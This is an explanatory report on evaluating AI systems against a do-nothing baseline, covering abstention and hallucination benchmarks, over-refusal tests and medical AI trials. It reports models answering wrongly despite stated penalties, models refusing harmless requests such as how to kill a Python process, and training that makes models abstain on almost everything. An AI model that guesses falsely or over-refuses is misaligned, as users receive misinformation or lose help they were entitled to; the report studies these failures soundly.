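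Claude 4.5 Haiku was cautious but didn't clear the bar either. Its hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues define as incorrect answers divided by all replies that weren't correct, was low at 26%. But it got only 16% of the questions right, and the hallucination rate implies that it got about 22% wrong. It scored about −6, while declining every question would have scored 0.

The number of models that score below zero depends on the choice of questions. If Artificial Analysis had added 6,000 more questions that every model answered correctly, GPT-5's score would have risen from −10 to 45, while the do-nothing agent would have stayed at 0. The negative scores show that these models answered far too often on hard questions, despite an instruction not to. Most models in 2025 may still have been better than nothing for ordinary users, who ask plenty of easy questions.

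A year later, scores are much higher. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the resulting leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 at its highest setting and gets 79% of the questions right.

Clearing the bar at zero is therefore no longer informative about the leading model, and a high score may not indicate restraint. Fable 5.2's accuracy and score imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and abstains or is partially correct on only about 9%. When it doesn't give a correct answer, it gives an incorrect one more than half the time. Models must have improved since 2025 mostly by knowing more, because even a model that never abstained would score 67 if it got 83.5% right.

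Raising the penalty would make the bar useful again. With the same answers, Fable 5.2 would score about 43 under a penalty of 3 and about −29 under a penalty of 9, well below the do-nothing agent. It might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, which is worth testing.

Artificial Analysis also ranks models by hallucination rate, and the do-nothing agent would come first with 0%. Two versions of Gemini 4 lead with 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is next with 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B is very small, and it probably gets its low rate by declining most questions. Anyone choosing a model should therefore look at both hallucination rate and accuracy.

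### Whether models obey the rule

A threshold in the prompt is useful only if models act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. It told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 1 to 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and raising the penalty hardly changed either figure. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time ties with the do-nothing agent at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 100, it loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

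The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment were more responsive. They were also newer and were given different questions. Models may be better at detecting that they can't recall a fact than at detecting a mistake in a calculation they have just completed.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that one open model, Gemma 27B, responds only partially to a stated confidence threshold. When the prompt stated no threshold, the model tended to abstain if its confidence was below about 39%. When the prompt stated one, an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, so the model gave its own confidence too little weight and was somewhat too cautious.

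*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. It tests 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training, on 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt stated the threshold, t, and that abstaining would earn t. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions did worse than the do-nothing agent, scoring between −1.08 and −0.23 on the penalty scale.

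Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". On a subset of 500 questions, average abstention changed as follows:

| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Threshold and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain on nearly everything, but with the line in place, the threshold had almost no effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models given the line had mostly turned into do-nothing agents. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they scored within about 0.01 points of the do-nothing agent on the scale that awards t for abstaining. An evaluator who added the line and saw abstention jump to 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were following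 the threshold rule.

Comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds is a stricter test. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, since its chance of being right hasn't changed. Without the extra line, the models made such inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40.1%.

The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon gave them a candidate answer together with its probability of being correct. If that probability is 80%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Some of them partly trusted their own judgement over the stated probability, so the score doesn't only reflect whether they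 can apply a rule, but it is still very low.

Moon also had a program, rather than the models, decide whether to answer. Each model estimated the probability that its answer was right, Moon corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and the program compared the result with t. The system then answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly beat the prompt with the extra line. But when the test questions came from a different, harder set than the ones used for the corrections, the system fell below the do-nothing agent at 0.75. An external threshold guarantees that a system will answer less as t rises, but not that its answers will be good enough.

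The main models in this study have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current models. One larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.33 above the do-nothing agent at a threshold of 0.75, but it also barely responded to changes in the threshold.

### Questions nobody can answer

The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have answers, so a model should abstain only if it doesn't know the answer. Other questions have no definite answer or leave out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give her, without stating the dog's weight. Any specific dose would be a guess and could hurt the dog.

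AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Its scenarios include unknown answers, false premises, missing context, unclear intentions, matters of opinion and events too recent for the model to know about. The researchers made some questions by deleting background information from mathematics and science problems. They count a reply as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, so asking for a missing detail, such as a dog's weight, would count.

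A test of 20 models mainly measured recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstained. Recall varied from nearly perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Larger models were hardly better, with almost no difference between Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason step by step made abstention 24% worse on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Models trained this way often invented information missing from the question, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning.

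The do-nothing agent would presumably have perfect recall if the grader counted silence as abstention. The benchmark therefore includes answerable questions to measure precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The researchers concentrated on recall because the models rarely abstained when they should have answered. That was reasonable for these models, but a developer who trained a new model to maximise recall could easily produce one that answers very little. The tested models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old now. The language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much.

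### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues suspected that instructions fail because training has already taught models to answer everything. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, therefore puts the penalty into the training reward, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%.

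The next table uses their results to calculate what three of these copies would score per 100 problems under different penalties:

| Penalty in training | No penalty in the test | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each copy does best under the penalty it trained with. The copy that trained without a penalty is the most accurate, but it scores well below the do-nothing agent when a wrong answer loses 10 points. A training penalty of 1 seems worthwhile here, because it removes nearly half of the wrong answers and only about one correct answer in 100.

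Too high a penalty can turn a model into a do-nothing agent. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This was better than answering everything, which would have lost an average of 2.36 points per puzzle. But a model trained with a penalty of 10 did much better, scoring 0.56 per puzzle under the same penalty of 20. That model nearly stopped answering too, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training before the rate fell to about 10%. A model that is often wrong can quickly raise its score by abstaining, but once it always abstains, it gets no more practice at answering correctly.

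Training one copy for each penalty is inconvenient, so the researchers also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separate copies.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to abstain with training a separate selector that decides whether to show the model's answer. It uses Qwen3-14B and averages the results over thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85. The comparison below is with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, corrected using known answers. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the do-nothing agent still gets 0.

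| | Share answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open, simple filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, the selector answered more questions and made fewer mistakes. On NQ-Open, an unfamiliar dataset, it improved on the filter but still did worse than always abstaining, partly because the grader rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording. After Terven and colleagues corrected the grades for the answers they had checked by hand, the NQ-Open score rose to about −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the selector did better or worse than always abstaining.

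The paper reports inconclusive attempts to train the model itself and describes a difficulty that may affect other projects. This kind of training compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If none of the replies is an abstention, raising the threshold t lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison stays the same and the model learns nothing about the threshold.

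### Refusing risky requests

Models also decline requests they could fulfil, because the answer might help someone do harm. If a safety test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers therefore pair safety tests with over-refusal tests, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones, and 600 harmful prompts as a check. OR-Bench found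 that the models best at rejecting harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A do-nothing agent is the extreme case, since it would get a perfect safety score but refuse every harmless prompt.

Small differences in over-refusal matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Model P refuses 99 of these and 5% of the harmless ones, while Model Q refuses 95 and 0.5%. P prevents four more harmful replies than Q but refuses about 445 more harmless requests, so it is the better choice only if a harmful reply is more than about 111 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Instructions for making a nerve agent easily meet that threshold, but a rude limerick probably doesn't, so it makes little sense to use a single refusal rate for all topics.

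Until it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI trained its models to judge whether a request was safe and then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly for questions that a hobbyist or an arsonist might ask, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, in which the model tries to be as helpful as it can without producing unsafe content. For the firework question, it might explain the general principles, leave out the precise figures and suggest consulting the manufacturer's instructions.

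The training reward multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness. With invented scores between 0 and 1, three replies to the firework question might compare like this:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice without dangerous details | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model can't do well under this reward by refusing everything. OpenAI reported that the method made its models more helpful and safer, particularly on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. But the reward multiplies two scores that are never negative, so no reply can score below a bare refusal that counts as no help, even if the reply leads to someone's death. The scale may work well for training, but an evaluator deciding whether to deploy a model needs one that scores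 causing harm below refusing.

### Users who needed an answer

Scoring an abstention as zero assumes that the user loses nothing by not getting an answer. This is roughly true for a trivia question the user can look up elsewhere, but false in an emergency, such as the earlier example of the child who swallowed bleach.

We can include this loss in the rule. If going without an answer costs the user n points, abstaining scores −n, and the model should answer when

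p > (L − n) ÷ (1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer loses n. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining if the chance of being right is above 75% when n is 0, or above 50% when n is 1. If n is 3 or more, any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. The do-nothing agent's score per question drops from 0 to −n, so models that were below the bar can end up above it.

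Penalizing unanswered questions would have changed the AA-Omniscience results. GPT-5 got about 39% right and 49% wrong, and the other 12% of its replies were abstentions or partially correct. If we treat all of that 12% as unanswered, GPT-5 beats the do-nothing agent when going without an answer is more than about an eighth as bad for the user as getting a wrong one. That condition seems plausible for someone who will check the answer anyway, but not for someone who will copy it into a legal document.

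The objection is therefore right about the zero, but it doesn't justify going back to right-or-wrong grading, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. That is a much worse assumption for most users. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the situation, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the right penalty often can't be inferred from the question.

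A model can avoid some of these losses by giving an uncertain answer along with its confidence. A user who reads "probably 1987, but I'm only about 60% sure" can decide whether that is good enough. Most of the tests above would mark this reply simply as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged answers too. Stated confidence also needs its own check, but testing calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and useless.

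## Judging medical AI against no AI and no treatment

For a medical AI system, doing nothing can mean that doctors work without the system or that patients go untreated. In most hospitals these are very different, because doctors still treat patients when a prediction model is switched off. But they may be the same for someone who can't get an appointment. Medical evaluators therefore need to know what care each patient would have received without the system.

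### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge prediction models and diagnostic tests by the decisions they lead to. The method assigns a score of zero to treating nobody, so a model that scores below zero does more harm than good.

The calculation starts with the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor and patient would choose to intervene. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

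The threshold follows the same rule as the one that tells a language model when to answer. If treating someone who is ill gains P and treating someone who isn't loses L, *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the threshold as L ÷ (L + P). Net benefit applies the same weights to a whole group of n patients, where t is the threshold probability:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

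Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the threshold is 20%. A false positive then has a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Two invented models each find 60 of the ill patients:

| Strategy | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 60 | 150 | 0.060 − 0.150 × 0.25 = 0.0225 |
| Model B | 60 | 250 | 0.060 − 0.250 × 0.25 = −0.0025 |
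| Treat everybody | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125 |

Model A is as good as a strategy that treats 22.5 ill patients per 1,000 and no healthy ones. Model B finds as many ill patients as Model A, but it treats so many healthy ones that treating nobody would be slightly better. Accuracy would rank treating nobody above Model A, because it counts a missed illness as no worse than an unnecessary treatment. Treating nobody is right for 90% of these patients, compared with 81% for Model A.

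Net benefit is above zero exactly when the share of treated patients who are actually ill is above the threshold. That share is 28.6% for Model A (60 of 210) and 19.4% for Model B (60 of 310), so only Model A passes at a 20% threshold.

### Treating everybody as the bar

Treating everybody does badly in this example, but its net benefit rises as the threshold falls, reaching zero when the threshold equals the share of patients who are ill, here 10%. Treating everybody beats Model A below a threshold of about 5%, and treating nobody beats it above 28.6%, so Model A is worth using only between those thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so readers can see where a model beats both alternatives without agreeing on a single threshold.

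Current practice is often either to treat everybody or to treat nobody. Men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, routinely get a biopsy, so a new model for these men has to do better than biopsying all of them. Men with low PSA don't normally get one, so a model for them has to do better than biopsying none of them.

When current practice is to treat everybody, a model's benefit is easier to understand as the number of treatments it avoids. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.043 for Model A and 0 for treating everybody. Dividing the difference by the weight of a false positive, 1/9, gives 0.39. Using Model A is therefore as good as sparing 39 in every 100 patients an unnecessary treatment without missing anyone who is ill. The hypothetical biopsy model in Vickers and colleagues' guide performs about as well.

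The threshold also depends on how effective the treatment is. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Its benefit and harm are equal for a patient with a 10% risk, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A more effective drug can therefore make a prediction model worth using, or make it unnecessary because doctors should treat everybody.

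Basic net benefit leaves out the harm from using the model. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would give a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the test were a blood sample and the answer were 1,000, Model A's net benefit at the 20% threshold would barely change. If the test were painful and the answer were 40, the deduction would be 0.025, and Model A would do worse than treating nobody.

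A model's net benefit can also disappear in a different group of patients. In *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, a model for predicting septic shock had a maximum net benefit of 0.343 among the patients used to develop it. In a later group, the maximum was about zero, and the model did about as well as the default strategies at most thresholds.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

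University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by its developer, Epic. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5.) Epic's figures were higher partly because it tested whether the model predicted sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it, and an alert has little value if the doctor is already treating the patient.

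Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92.

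The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Their figures are enough to estimate net benefit:

| Health system | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, threshold of 10% | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | +26 | +11 |
| Emory | 25% | +14 | +5 |
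| MetroHealth | 20% | +6 | 0 |
| University of Michigan | 13% | +6 | −17 |

At a threshold of 10%, the model beats ignoring everybody at all four sites. That threshold might suit a quick check by a nurse, where nine wasted visits for each real case seem acceptable. A threshold of 20% might suit a more burdensome response, but at that threshold Michigan's alerts would do more harm than good. Michigan could set a higher alert level to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more cases. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases.

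These calculations count each patient once, but the software makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Over a 12-hour period, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an equally large difference at three hospitals near Boston. Counting predictions instead of patients raised the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24 and lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62.

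Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to protect their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began. They used Epic's general version, and a version tuned to local patients would probably do better. Still, net benefit assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, which isn't true if staff start to ignore alerts after the twentieth.

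Treating nobody is also the wrong bar for deciding whether to keep the software, because doctors look for sepsis without it. Wong and colleagues compared the alerts with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. In the cases the model caught, its alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site, which could be enough time to help. But all four health systems had used the first version's alerts before switching to the second, so the study has no group of patients without alerts, and its design prevented it from measuring deaths. It shows that the new model is better than the old one and often faster than clinicians, but not that patients do better with alerts than without them.

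### Choosing a comparator for a trial

A randomized trial can show whether a medical AI helps patients, but its designers have to decide what the control group gets. ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups in drug trials, covers placebo, no-treatment and active controls, among others. Trials of therapy often put the control group on a waiting list, while trials of hospital software usually compare the software with current practice, known as usual care.

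| Comparator | What beating it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | The whole package, including the extra attention, is better than nothing | Participants know they got nothing, which can affect how they say they feel |
| Placebo | The treatment does more than raise expectations | A convincing fake is hard to build for a chatbot |
| Waiting list | Starting now is better than waiting | People may put off other ways of getting help |
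| Usual care | The system improves on what patients get today | Usual care differs between places |
| Active rival | The system is better than a specific alternative | A tie doesn't show that either one works |

The last weakness matters when a trial aims to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one, because two useless treatments would also perform equally well. ICH E10 therefore calls for evidence that the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Including a third group that gets a placebo or no treatment is one way to provide this evidence.

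### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group used Therabot for four weeks and the other joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%.

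The 51% figure is measured from users' own condition at the start of the trial. People tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad, and many improve without treatment. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Therabot still clears the bar of no treatment, by 3.7 points.

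Critics of waiting-list comparisons say this bar is too low. Therabot's users got daily prompts and something new to try, and almost any friendly program might have helped them as much. People who expect treatment later may also do less to help themselves in the meantime, which would leave them worse off than if they had never joined the waiting list.

On the other hand, many people do wait. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al., 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems don't seek professional help, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries.

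A waiting list can also be hard to beat. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people in London waiting for National Health Service therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial randomised only 76 people and lost track of 30, so it can't rule out a useful effect, but it shows why a before-and-after figure needs a control group.

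### Chatbots against active rivals

Later trials have compared AI with tougher alternatives. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression to an AI app called Limbic Care or to a digital workbook. Both taught the same exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but after six weeks the two groups' symptoms had improved by similar amounts.

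The result is fairly disappointing for the app, since a workbook is cheaper and simpler. Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in either group came from the exercises. Limbic, which makes the app, employs researchers who worked on the study.

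Kuta and colleagues avoided this problem by using three groups. For three weeks, 44 people used a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 used ordinary ChatGPT and 43 got nothing. Compared with nothing, both chatbots reduced depression on one of two scales, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. Neither had a significant effect on the other depression scale, anxiety or well-being, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

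ChatMind, the therapy chatbot, cleared the do-nothing bar on one of four measures but did not outperform ChatGPT, a free general-purpose chatbot. The trial was small and its volunteers weren't seeking treatment, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

A larger trial compared Kai, a chatbot that students could message at any time, with both a waiting list and group therapy. Psychologists led weekly 90-minute group sessions for 331 students over 12 weeks, while 328 students waited, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* reports that Kai reduced depression by about 2 points more than waiting did, but that there was no significant difference between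 Kai and group therapy.

Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, a companion analysis, reports that among participants who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% of Kai users no longer had them at the end, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy. However, the analysis doesn't list anxiety among the outcomes on which group therapy beat the waiting list, so group therapy apparently didn't work for anxiety, and doing better than it isn't impressive. The lead researcher is also Kai's chief psychologist, so an independent replication would be useful.

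These trials suggest that a waiting list is a fair bar for someone who would otherwise wait. It is too low for a health service choosing what to buy, because a workbook or a general chatbot may give patients the same benefit for less money. A trial with three groups costs more, but it can compare the AI with both a waiting list and a cheaper alternative.

### Two readers, with and without AI

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists already read each mammogram, so AI must clear a much higher bar in a trial against usual care than in one against no screening. The deferral studies described earlier used old records or let radiologists choose when to use AI. The Swedish MASAI trial instead randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support.

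Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* describes an AI system that gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas the AI's confident decisions in the German simulation replaced radiologists entirely.

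*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports early results in which AI support found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

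HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases against 93. The trial met its aim of showing non-inferiority, meaning that AI support is not worse than two readers by more than a margin set in advance. A difference of 11 cases is too small to prove that AI support prevents interval cancers. The medical reference service epocrates reports that AI-supported screening caught a significantly larger share of all cancers than standard reading, which caught 73.8%, and that both cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

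For a health service, non-inferiority is enough if the system also saves something valuable, and this one saves nearly half of the radiologists' reading time. The result doesn't support replacing the radiologists, because at least one of them read each woman's images in both groups.

### Primary care in Nairobi

Usual care can be very different elsewhere. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi that provide primary and urgent care around the clock. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's attempts to help its clinicians with software. An early system used decision trees, which couldn't cope with the variety of patients. Its successor, the first version of AI Consult, used a language model but gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda checked 100 randomly chosen cases for safety before developing it further.

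The later version checks the clinician's decisions during the visit and warns of possible errors, leaving the final decision to the clinician. The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Some clinicians used AI Consult and others worked as before. Independent doctors looked for mistakes in a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

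The comparison is directly relevant to Penda's decision, since its patients would otherwise see clinicians without AI Consult. But fewer errors in the records are only indirect evidence of better health, and OpenAI, whose model the system uses, took part in the study. The result is also weak evidence about patients who use a chatbot instead of visiting a clinic, because AI Consult was used by trained clinicians who examined the patient and could overrule it.

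### When advice leaves something out

Doctors and patients also ask language models directly for medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that includes a do-nothing agent. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients.

For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counts as harm by commission. The harm is severe if all three physicians rated the omitted action 9 or the recommended action 1. A language model then compared each system's advice with the list, and its verdicts agreed with physicians' about as closely as the physicians agreed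 with each other.

Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The 20 language models and four clinical search tools in the main comparison all did better, with rates from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of their severe errors were omissions, which a busy doctor may find harder to notice than wrong advice.

Wu and colleagues say that the result raises the question "compared with what?", and that anyone worried about harm from AI should also consider the harm of the status quo. They are right, but the status quo for these patients wasn't doing nothing, since each had a doctor who had noticed a problem and written to a specialist. The 37% is a relevant bar where no doctor or specialist would reply, but a very low one elsewhere.

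Doing nothing can mean giving no advice or giving no treatment. In one of the cases, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 gave a strong answer, which was to cancel that dose and consult her oncologist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker one, which was to go ahead with extra medication and monitoring. With no advice, she may receive the infusion as planned, whereas withholding treatment would spare her the dangerous dose.

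An AI system could also lower the overall rate of harm while harming some patients who would have been safe had it done nothing, as with the treatment that cured most patients and killed some. Less than 20% of the models' severe errors were harms by commission, but the do-nothing agent causes none.

The benchmark's main score, an F1 score that gives more weight to severe errors, can't show whether a system is worse than doing nothing. The do-nothing agent scores zero, and no system can score lower, even if all its advice is dangerous. The rate of severe harm is more useful for this comparison.

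The omission figures may also be too high. Wu and colleagues found that their grader was strict about actions that a reply implied but didn't state. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the rates may differ in an emergency department.

*First, do NOHARM* also includes a comparison with doctors working without AI. In a randomised study, 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They had only conventional resources for two, access to GPT-5.4 for another two and any tools they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Plans that included all of its recommendations would have outscored both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice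 as they had used it. These results are more useful to a hospital than the 37%, because its realistic choice is between doctors with AI and doctors without it.

*IatroBench* (2026) also measures omissions in medical advice, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its results depend heavily on the topic. On three harm-reduction questions, which concern making a risky activity less dangerous, GPT-5.2 scored 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0, while Claude Opus scored 0, 0 and 1.0. GPT-5.2 gave no response in seven other cases, which the results table marks with a dash. Leaving these cases out of an average would make a model that doesn't reply look better than it is, because a user who got no reply might have suffered as much as one who got a poor reply.

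### What the American regulator compares

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many kinds of medical software as devices. For high-risk devices and new types of device, it weighs the probable benefits to patients against the probable risks. Under its 2019 guidance, it also considers factors such as how uncertain the evidence is, how much risk patients are willing to accept and what alternatives exist. The FDA may still approve a device with a small and uncertain benefit if the benefits outweigh the risks and patients have no alternative, but it might reject the same device if a good treatment were already available.

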